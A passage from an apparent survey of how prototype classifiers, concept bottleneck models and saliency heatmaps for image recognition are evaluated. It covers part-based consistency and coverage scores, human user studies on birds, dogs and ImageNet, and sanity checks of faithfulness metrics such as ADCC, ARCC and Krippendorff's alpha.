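Scores from different papers cannot be compared directly. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a consistency of 56.0 for ProtoPNet on CUB, twice the figure in the table, and a stability of 42.0, compared with 56.7 in the table. They cropped the photographs to the bird and enlarged them to 448 by 448 pixels, while OPAL used 224 by 224, which may explain part of the difference. Their own classifier, AMP, scored 76.8 for consistency, but they did not test LucidPPN, so this score does not show that AMP is better.

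Accuracy comparisons have a similar problem. On CUB, OPAL slightly outperforms an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny, which reached 84.2% in Carretero and colleagues' tests. But Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% for the same type of network. Compared with that figure, OPAL's prototypes would lower accuracy by almost three points.

Purity has proved just as sensitive to the set-up. Michalski and colleagues cite a purity of 0.92 for PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.63 with a ResNet-50. The original PIP-Net uses a fine grid of 28 by 28 cells. When Janusz and colleagues used the usual 7 by 7 grid and trained only the last stage of the network, PIP-Net's purity fell to 0.35, below ProtoPNet's 0.44 and ProtoQuant's 0.47. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the fall comes from the coarser grid.

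Schlinge and colleagues also used a 7 by 7 grid for the three designs they tested. They found low consistency in all three, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. A prototype often seemed to have a clear meaning in one photograph but covered several body parts across the whole test set. Their consistency measure averages over the body parts instead of taking the largest share, so its values are lower and can't be compared with those in the table. They concede that their training was not optimal, and their accuracies for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on CUB and Stanford Cars were 5 to 10 points below the original ones.

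### Redundant and background prototypes

A set of prototypes can explain little even when each one is consistent, because several may mark the same thing. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show one example in which six of ten ProtoPNet prototypes for a species mark nearly the same wing pattern, and another in which five of the ten for the American goldfinch mark the background.

Jia and colleagues trace this to the way classifiers learn. Late in training, the features of all photographs of a class move towards a single average, and unconstrained prototypes follow them. AMP therefore forces the prototypes of a class to stay at right angles to each other in the network's feature space. Without this constraint, its consistency fell from 76.8 to 65.0 and its accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2%. This is better evidence that the constraint works than that the explanation is right, since the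 constraint could help for other reasons. Prototypes at right angles can still mark the same part of the bird, so AMP also has a penalty for overlapping heatmaps.

Lin and Wright propose two measures of the whole set. They assign a prototype to a body part if its region covers more than 20% of that part. Precision is the share of prototypes with at least one part, recall is the share of parts with at least one prototype, and

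$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{precision} \times \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}$$

If five of ten prototypes land on the bird and together cover six of its 15 parts, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4, and Coverage is 0.44. Diversity is 1 minus the average of how much prototypes on the same part overlap and how unevenly prototypes are spread over the parts.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
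|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with foreground training | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

DAPL is Lin and Wright's own classifier, in which each prototype of a species uses a different part of the network's attention. The last version also learned from outlines of the birds and was penalised for marking the background. Coverage has the same weakness as consistency, because a region that fills the whole photograph covers every part. Diversity would penalise several such regions for overlapping, so coverage and diversity should be read together.

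A background prototype is a fault only if the aim is plausibility, because the classifier may have used the background. Lin and Wright themselves found that allowing a moderate amount of background gave the best accuracy.

ProtoPNet's developers suggested pruning, or deleting the prototypes that seem to mark the background. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on CUB, it removed only about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, and the rest marked nearly as much background as before. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they take as a sign that the deleted prototypes had contributed to the labels. But accuracy varied by more than a point between training runs, so the fall may be due to chance.

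### Where concept predictors look

A concept bottleneck model has the same two gaps in a different form. It computes the species score from predicted traits in a way that readers can inspect, but the traits themselves come from an ordinary network, which may predict "white throat" from some other part of the image.

High accuracy on the traits does not rule this out. A network trained only on Laysan and sooty albatrosses could predict the white throat perfectly from the bill, which also differs between the two species. The problem is worse if the trait labels describe the species instead of the photograph, as in the cleaned list of CUB attributes that Vandenhende and colleagues used. Every photograph of a Laysan albatross then has the label "white throat", even if the throat is out of view. The network can recognise the species from any cue and infer the traits from the species.

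Schlinge and colleagues trained prototype networks to predict 49 visible traits in Animals with Attributes 2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animals whose trait labels describe whole classes rather than individual images. The networks predicted the traits well, with F1 scores between 92% and 94%, but apparently did not show clearly where they had detected them. The prototypes were hard to interpret, and the researchers could hardly make out even a concept such as a zebra's stripes. One of the networks, PIP-Net, often marked the background. The evidence is limited because these were not concept bottleneck models and because the researchers, who had no outlines of the animals, had to judge the heatmaps by eye.

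CUB's part annotations allow a stricter test, in which an evaluator could compute a heatmap for the "white throat" output and check whether its peak lies near the annotated throat. The heatmap may be wrong too, so editing the photograph as well would be safer, as in the test of written reasons. Painting the throat black should lower the prediction, but painting the bill black should not. If a network still predicts "white throat" with full confidence when the throat is hidden, it must be inferring it from something else.

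### What is known on ImageNet

Most of the scores above exist only for CUB because they require labelled body parts. Carretero and colleagues used five fine-grained datasets but found part annotations only for CUB. Schlinge and colleagues also limited their part and background measures to CUB because other datasets lacked the annotations. Jia and colleagues do report consistency for Stanford Cars (26.5 for ProtoPNet and 50.2 for AMP), but they do not say which part annotations they used.

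On ImageNet, the published results are mainly accuracies:

| Network | Ordinary classifier | Prototype classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.7% | OPAL, 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | ProtoQuant, 77.9%; InfoDisent, 67.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | ProtoQuant, 82.9%; InfoDisent, 82.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | ProtoQuant, 80.1%; InfoDisent, 79.2% |

Prototype classifiers can therefore handle 1,000 varied classes with little loss of accuracy, which was difficult for earlier designs. Few studies have tested whether their prototypes have stable meanings at this scale. Janusz and colleagues show a photograph of a daisy with prototypes whose best matches come from several classes. They regard this as useful sharing of visual elements, but a prototype that mixes unrelated features could produce the same matches.

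*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses a measure called purity that needs no part labels. It is the activation of one feature map at a location divided by the overall size of all the activations there, which is a different quantity from the purity used on CUB. A high value means that one feature map dominates there, but a person might still see several things in the patches that activate it.

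The misalignment test needs no part labels either, so evaluators could run it on ImageNet now. They could use the ImageNet-S outlines to measure how often prototypes mark the background. To measure purity as it is defined on CUB, somebody would have to label patches by hand. At ten prototypes per class, ProtoQuant's rule of thumb, a model would have 10,000 prototypes on ImageNet. That is too many to inspect, but a random sample of 100 prototypes with ten patches each would require only 1,000 labels.

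## Testing explanations with people

A prototype that stays on the same body part in every photograph, or a heatmap with an excellent deletion score, may still not help anyone use the classifier. Measuring usefulness requires an experiment with people, and the results depend heavily on the task researchers choose.

### Four tasks

| Task | What participants do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
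| Accept or reject | Decide whether the classifier's label is right, given the photograph and an explanation | The explanation helps people catch errors |
| Pick the right label | Compare explanations for several labels and choose the correct label | Explanations for right and wrong labels look different |
| Forward simulation | Study explanations, then predict the classifier's output | People have learned how the classifier behaves |
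| Unaided classification | Study explanations, then label new photographs without help | The explanations teach the subject |

The tasks can call for different answers to the same photograph. If a classifier labels any dog on snow a wolf, a participant who sees a husky on snow should predict "wolf" in forward simulation but reject that label in the accept-or-reject task. Goyal and colleagues' experiment on learning bird species used unaided classification, in which the classifier's prediction no longer matters.

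Accept-or-reject results also depend on how many of the labels are correct. If a share $c$ of the labels is correct, and participants accept a share $a$ of the correct labels and reject a share $r$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a + (1 - c)\,r$$

An explanation that merely makes people more trusting can appear to help in one experiment and do harm in another, depending on how many of the labels are correct. Suppose a trusting group accepts 90% of the correct labels and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, while a sceptical group accepts 75% and rejects 60%. If 80% of the labels are correct, the trusting group is 80% accurate and the sceptical group 72%. If only a third are correct, the figures are 57% and 65%. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rate for correct labels ($a$) and the rejection rate for wrong labels ($r$) separately.

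Forward simulation has a different weakness if participants can see the explanations during the test. A method could reveal the answer by colouring every photograph red for one label and blue for the other. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by showing explanations only while participants are learning.

### Controls

The most important control is a group that does the same task without an explanation. If the other groups see the classifier's confidence, this group should see it too, because a confidence of 35% can make people doubt a label even without an explanation. Another group can see a control map that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as the output of a salient-object detector, to test whether any benefit of the explanations comes from information about the classifier.

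Researchers also have to decide whether to show participants the class names. Someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can judge the label "lorikeet" without using the explanation. Hiding the name removes this shortcut but makes the task less like real use.

Each participant should normally see only one type of explanation. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier design in which people saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, because practice alone could have improved their answers.

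User studies are also small compared with computed tests. In the dog experiment below, the standard deviation of accuracy between participants is typically 11 percentage points. With that much variation and 30 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between two groups extends about 5.6 points either side. Narrowing it to 3 points either side takes about 103 people per group.

### Checking labels on ImageNet and Stanford Dogs

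Nguyen and colleagues gave the accept-or-reject task to 320 lay participants, 161 on ImageNet and 159 on Stanford Dogs. The classifier was a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the confidence score, a short definition of the class and three random training images from it. Four of the five groups also saw an explanation:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
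|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the regions of a given size that best preserve the class's probability. The nearest training images are those in the predicted class whose network features are most similar to the photograph's.

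On ImageNet, the nearest images were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the salient-object detector. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM was 0.14 points better than confidence alone, but with groups of this size the interval extends about 4 points in either direction, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

On dogs, people did significantly worse with the nearest images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. They did not do significantly worse with Grad-CAM, so the table doesn't show that heatmaps in general make people worse at judging breeds.

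The mix of photographs was also unusual. For each dataset, the researchers used 150 correctly labelled photographs, 150 mislabelled ones and 150 adversarial images, which they had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's average on the dog photographs. Most explanations made people accept labels more often, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

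Nguyen and colleagues then left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how common each kind is in the original datasets. For dogs, accepting every label above a fixed confidence, with no person involved, was 81.1% accurate. People with only the confidence score, or with a heatmap as well, did worse. People with the nearest training images reached 82.9%, the best result, although the same explanation had come second to last in the mixed test.

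On ImageNet, the fixed rule reached 80.8%, people shown confidence scores 84.8%, and people shown heatmaps up to 88.8%. But people shown the salient-object detector's maps also scored at least about 6 points above the fixed rule. Much of the heatmaps' benefit here may come from drawing attention to the object, which doesn't require explaining the classifier.

The researchers repeated the mixed ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were 68.0% accurate, and the six who used the nearest images were 76.7% accurate. Participants who used the nearest images were also more accurate in the larger experiment, but a few unusually good or bad participants could have produced the difference in this smaller test.

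Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tried to make example images more informative. Their two classifiers compare a photograph with training images using five pairs of matching patches, and the explanation marks those pairs. About 60 people tested each of six conditions on both ImageNet and CUB, with equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

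The marked patches were more useful than ordinary nearest images, and helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than the other explanations did. The researchers also let the classifier decide when it was confident and gave people the remaining photographs. Combining them this way was more accurate than using the classifier or people alone, on both bird and everyday images.

The explanations came from different classifiers, which complicates the comparison. Each classifier made its own errors, and the confidence scores measured different things. The score was a softmax probability for an ordinary ResNet-50, while for the others it was the share of the 20 best-matching training images that belonged to the predicted class. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also showed some participants the same training images without the marked patches, which better isolates the effect of the marks. They did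 not test heatmaps.

### Picking the right label with the names hidden

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, to compare heatmaps with prototype explanations on the same tasks. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the correct label, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table includes ProtoTree, a prototype classifier that reaches a label by checking whether prototypes are present, one after another.

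| Dataset and method | Correct predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct label picked, classifier right | Correct label picked, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| CUB, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| CUB, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| CUB, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
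| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the experiment had no control group without explanations. The researchers left it out because, with the names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information. This is a good reason in the distinction task, where chance is known, but in the agreement task a control group would have shown how often people say "right" by default. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of heatmaps, describes chance as perhaps the weakest baseline for such experiments.

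Faithful explanations could also lead to low scores for wrong predictions in the distinction task, because a faithful explanation of an error should make the wrong label look like the classifier's prediction. When Kim and colleagues asked participants which label the classifier had predicted, those with Grad-CAM on CUB answered correctly for 53.6% of the wrong predictions, twice as often as they found the correct label. The heatmaps gave participants some information about what the classifier had predicted, but didn't show them that the prediction was wrong.

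Participants still liked having explanations. They said a classifier without explanations would need to be 6.2 points more accurate for them to choose it for a low-risk use such as bird recognition, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. After seeing their own test results, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method. A survey that asks only whether people like or understand an explanation can therefore make it seem better than it is.

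Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several of *HIVE*'s questions about prototypes:

- Participants had to rate similarity on a fine scale, although people may disagree about what each point on it means.
- The test used species labels to judge prototypes, although there was no sign that participants knew the differences between 200 kinds of birds.
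- The rectangles around prototypes often covered much more than the region that had activated them.
- The interface grouped prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, so participants did not follow the classifier's actual procedure.

The last objection matters most for claims about ProtoPNet, which adds up weighted similarities that participants couldn't see. Kim and colleagues simplified the display because the full explanation overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Their result therefore applies to the simplified display, and people shown the full explanation might do better or worse. The objections hardly affect the Grad-CAM results.

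The statistical evidence that ProtoPNet's similarities don't match people's is also weak. The two rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was significant. Negative values apparently indicate agreement. Judging by the p-values, each correlation was calculated from about ten pairs of values. ProtoTree's correlation of 0.06 is more troubling because it suggests that people and the classifier hardly agreed.

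Davoodi and colleagues instead show people two prototypes from different methods, with the activated region outlined more exactly, and ask which is better. This question is easier to answer consistently, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Predicting the classifier's output

Colin and colleagues used forward simulation in three settings with 1,150 participants. One classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. Another identified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third classified a subset of ImageNet, chosen so that the classifier mislabeled half of the images. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's output and a heatmap, then predicted the output for new photographs without heatmaps. They did this in three sessions so that the researchers could track learning.

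The usefulness of a method after $K$ examples is

$$U_K = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ examples with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy after the same examples without heatmaps}}$$

In the first husky session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the outputs, compared with 55.7% for people who had seen none. The ratio is 1.39, and a ratio above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The table summarises all three sessions.

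| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heatmaps clearly helped people discover that the husky classifier relied on the background. A red patch over snow is easy to understand, and the same rule applies to the next photograph. Heatmaps helped less on leaves, but still more than the control map did. None of the methods helped on ImageNet, where participants needed to understand why an otherwise good classifier failed.

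Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, but their table doesn't obviously support this. Grad-CAM did much better than SmoothGrad on huskies and slightly better on average across the three settings. With about 30 people per condition, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments also found limits to what people learn from heatmaps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed participants heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The heatmaps helped participants notice some features that the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. A person who notices that a network responds to a wheel can't tell from that alone what it will do when the wheel is partly hidden or when two vehicles are in view.

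In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts had mattered more to a classifier. They were correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

### Naming traits to tell two sparrows apart

An explanation can also be a list of named traits instead of a coloured region. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) had 342 people tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows in CUB photographs. Their concept bottleneck model used six traits, such as a striped chest and a white throat. Each person labelled ten photographs, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

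| Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Predicted species | 79% |
| Predicted species and traits | 82% |
| Predicted species and traits that participants could change | 83% |

Changing a trait updated the predicted species, so a participant who saw stripes that the model had missed could correct the mistake. Both groups with traits did significantly better than people without support. The group that saw only the predicted species did not, but it also did not differ significantly from the groups with traits. The experiment is therefore evidence that showing the predicted species and traits together helps people, but it does not establish that the traits add any benefit.

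A significant advantage over the label alone appeared only when Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 of 86 people who had never changed a trait. The remaining participants, who were 86% accurate, may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference in a parallel experiment on fraudulent emails. This is somewhat reassuring, but careful people may gain more from looking closely at a bird than from rereading an email.

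Participants who could change traits changed 33% of those the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. When the model predicted the wrong species, its support seems to have misled people. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy in these cases was roughly 70% without support and 50% with traits that participants could not change. These figures are imprecise because each person saw only two such photographs, and the paper reports no significant difference on these photographs.

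The researchers made the task easier by choosing photographs that showed all six traits and checking the trait labels by hand. A survey team would work with unselected photographs, so the benefit in the field could well be smaller.

Letting people explore an explanation may make it easier to understand. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Participants liked pointing at a region to see the name of the body part, but many felt overwhelmed when they could edit the bird and watch the explanation change. The study measured preferences and did not test whether participants identified birds more accurately.

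### Whether automatic scores predict human performance

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three easily computed scores, the pointing game, IoU and the localisation score, predict how much an explanation helps people. If such scores did, evaluators could skip most user studies. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the scores' correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

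These correlations are low, but the test was not very sensitive. As few as two people judged some photographs with a given heatmap, so the accuracy for a single photograph was a rough estimate. The researchers also used only correctly labelled photographs, for which the right answer was always to accept the label. The correlations therefore show that well-placed heatmaps did not make people much more willing to accept correct labels, but not whether such heatmaps help people recognise wrong ones.

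Kim and colleagues found near-zero correlations between localisation scores and people's confidence in the agreement task, and no meaningful relationship in the distinction task. This is hardly surprising, since a box around a bird doesn't mark what distinguishes its species.

Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they tried predicted when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a heatmap looks, or how hard it is to tell which feature it marks, predicted usefulness better. However, a comparison of only six attribution methods can miss a moderate relationship, and methods that differ in faithfulness usually differ in appearance too.

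Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods on ImageNet using people's ratings, their performance on objective tasks, and automatic scores. According to Baer and colleagues, the best method depended on the kind of evaluation. An evaluator who reports only one kind could therefore recommend a different method depending on which kind they choose.

Baer and colleagues removed the differences in appearance by creating the explanations themselves. Their 200 participants saw curves that rose and fell at random, each with an added peak or valley that determined whether a simulated classifier answered A or B. A heatmap marked this feature, and the researchers varied its position so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked region covered the feature. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answer for 20 more. The heatmap stayed visible, but it could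 not reveal the answer because it marked peaks and valleys the same way.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. It therefore does not show that a heatmap can safely be 15% wrong.

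Accuracy fell by similar amounts from the 100% level to the 85% level and from 85% to 70%, but it hardly fell from 70% to 55%. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold in this pattern. It would also fit a steady decline that stops at chance, because accuracy at the 70% level was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the heatmaps were 100% correct, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the answers right, but many others scored near chance. Participants' ratings of their own understanding reflected little of this difficulty. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed that they understood how the system worked, compared with 59% at 100%.

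This is the best evidence that correctness itself affects understanding, because nothing else about the heatmaps changed. It applies only partly to photographs. People can recognise a bird without a heatmap, which may compensate for a bad explanation or make a false one more persuasive. The correctness levels also have no equivalent on the usual scales. Nobody knows what overlap corresponds to a deletion score of 0.29, so an evaluator can't use the result to judge whether RISE is correct enough for a birdwatcher. Finally, the simulated classifier was always right and used a single feature, whereas a faithful heatmap of a real classifier may have to mark several features or explain a mistake.

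Experiments with images have mostly compared good explanations with plainly bad ones. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at classifying birds, especially people who were not experts. In another, by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect written explanations of architectural styles also made people perform worse later, when they had no help. These results indicate that bad explanations can do harm, but they do not show how much a small gain in faithfulness would help people.

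### Everyday objects, breeds and species

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that heatmaps help people check labels for everyday objects but not for dog breeds. Other experiments found the opposite pattern. With class names hidden, Grad-CAM was more useful on CUB's bird species than on ImageNet (71.2% and 51.2% when the classifier was right). In forward simulation, heatmaps helped with leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, but not with ImageNet. Fine-grained classes alone therefore don't explain the failure on dogs.

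The task probably accounts for some of the difference. People need to know the breed to check a breed label, but they only need to know the classifier to predict its output. No experiment has varied the task while keeping the photographs, classifier and heatmaps the same, so this remains a conjecture.

Nguyen and colleagues partly tested the effect of prior knowledge. They asked participants before each trial whether they knew the class, and estimated that knowing it accounted for about 1 to 6 points of accuracy. They also suggested that ImageNet is easier because about half of its classes are man-made objects. But they did not compare dog experts with novices, so they couldn't establish whether a heatmap helps people who know what to look for.

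Several other proposed causes rest on examples or general reasoning:

- The heatmaps on dogs were often too coarse to single out the feature that separates two breeds.
- Nguyen and colleagues saw nearest training images of a breed almost identical to the correct one, which might persuade a novice to accept a wrong label.
- Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, suggests that heatmaps reveal where a classifier looks without revealing what it perceives there. A red patch on a sparrow's breast could refer to its colour, its streaks or a single spot.
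- Fel also considers the possibility that classifiers rely on features unlike those people use, in which case even a good explanation would be hard to follow.

The sparrow experiment named the traits, so it is consistent with the idea that people need to know what the classifier found. But the traits did not help significantly more than the species label, and there was no heatmap group. Bogani and colleagues recommend concept models for difficult tasks with clearly visible traits, because support with traits worked better on sparrows than on emails. The two experiments differed in both difficulty and trait visibility, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

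In a direct test, researchers would give experienced birdwatchers and novices the same sparrow photographs, labels and confidence scores. Some participants in each group would get nothing more, some a heatmap, some the heatmap with the marked trait named, and some only the name of the trait. If naming the trait helped novices much more than the heatmap did, that would support Fel's suggestion. If heatmaps helped only the birdwatchers, lack of knowledge would be the more likely cause.

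## Checking the tests and reporting a ranking

Experiments with people are too expensive to repeat for every new attribution method, so most rankings rely on computed metrics. These metrics need testing too. A good metric should give worthless heatmaps a low score, agree with known answers where they exist, and rank methods in a similar order from one photograph to the next. It should also agree with other metrics meant to measure the same thing. Several teams have run these checks, and commonly used metrics often fail them.

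### Scores for worthless heatmaps

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues tested several metrics with three kinds of heatmap that contain no information about the classifier. The first had random scores, and the second had a score of 1 at every pixel except one, which had a score of 0. The third, HalfCAM, had a score of 0.5 at every pixel except two, which had scores of 0 and 1. They compared these with heatmaps from real methods, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks.

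HalfCAM scored about as well as the real methods on Average Drop, which fades each pixel according to its score and measures how much the probability falls. HalfCAM halves every pixel value, which reduces the contrast but leaves the whole bird visible, so the probability likely falls very little.

HalfCAM also did well on ADCC, a composite score that was supposed to catch such heatmaps. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three parts:

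$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{Coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{Complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}}$$

AD is the Average Drop as a fraction. Complexity is the heatmap's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a second one computed from the faded photograph. A heatmap of all ones has a complexity of 1 and so gets the worst possible composite score (ADCC), but HalfCAM has a complexity of only about 0.5. If HalfCAM's heatmap is the same for every image, its coherency is 1. With an Average Drop of 0.1, its ADCC is then 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73.

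Domeniconi and colleagues propose ARCC, which replaces 1 − AD with the ROAD score, the difference between removing the least and the most relevant pixels first. HalfCAM gives nearly all pixels the same score, so the order of removal is arbitrary and the ROAD score is close to zero. If the ROAD score is 0.02, ARCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 50) = 0.06. In the experiment, all three worthless heatmaps scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

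In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran a broader test with 14 metrics, nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random scores, a central blob and an edge detector. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR10. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummy maps low across the networks and datasets. Pixel flipping, a form of deletion, ranked random scores well on ResNet-50. Another metric, which checks whether the probability rises steadily as pixels return, ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

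A good rank for the blob doesn't always mean the metric is flawed. If the object is in the middle of the photograph, the blob may cover much of what the classifier used and rightly rank above a noisy gradient. But a good rank for random scores indicates a problem with the metric. They may rank well because removing scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole photograph at once.

### Agreement with known answers

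A metric can reject worthless heatmaps and still rank real methods badly. To test this, Domeniconi and colleagues placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not predict the label. The networks were about 99% accurate. The researchers measured how closely heatmaps from ten methods matched the shape's true position, then computed how strongly each metric correlated with that similarity. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, using its overall score as the known answer.

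ARCC had the strongest correlation on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop had the weakest correlation on both datasets, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

The evidence for ARCC is weaker than the evidence against Average Drop. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, so it may not have used the whole shape. The researchers also applied Grad-CAM and related methods to an early layer instead of the usual last one, so the results may not carry over to ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps.

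Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every score in one heatmap to the power of 1/8, which makes faint regions almost as bright as strong ones, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. This sensitivity to size is useful if people will read the heatmap, but it does little to show which pixels the classifier used.

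They then used ARCC to evaluate their own method, RefineCAM, which multiplies heatmaps from several layers. RefineCAM raised the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.47 to 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 tends to make them smaller, which improves the complexity part of ARCC even if the heatmap is no more faithful. Separate ROAD scores would show how much of the gain came from ranking the pixels better.

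### Stability from one photograph to the next

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a check from psychological testing. They treated each photograph as a judge who ranks the attribution methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

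The experiment used one small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR10, all 10,000 test images, four attribution methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha was 0.48, for deletion with the dataset's average colour as the fill, which means that rankings differed between photographs about half as much as random rankings would. Without the edge detector, which consistently ranked low under deletion, alpha fell to 0.37. With random colours as the fill, alpha was 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it.

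The average ranking can be precise even when alpha is low. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals for the average deletion scores were so narrow that they were barely visible in the published graphs. The ranking could be accurate for the dataset as a whole but still be a poor predictor of which method will do best on an individual image.

Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid metric must be reliable, but a low alpha may also reflect real differences between photographs. If Grad-CAM explains large birds best and Integrated Gradients explains small ones best, even a perfect metric would rank the two methods inconsistently across photographs. An evaluator could check for this by computing alpha separately for large and small birds.

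Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues extended the check to eight datasets in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024), using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most metrics again had low consistency, and no faithfulness metric was the most consistent on every dataset. They recommend reporting how often one method beats another as well as the average difference. DeepSHAP, for example, is based on DeepLIFT but needs more computation. It beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but lost on most MNIST images.

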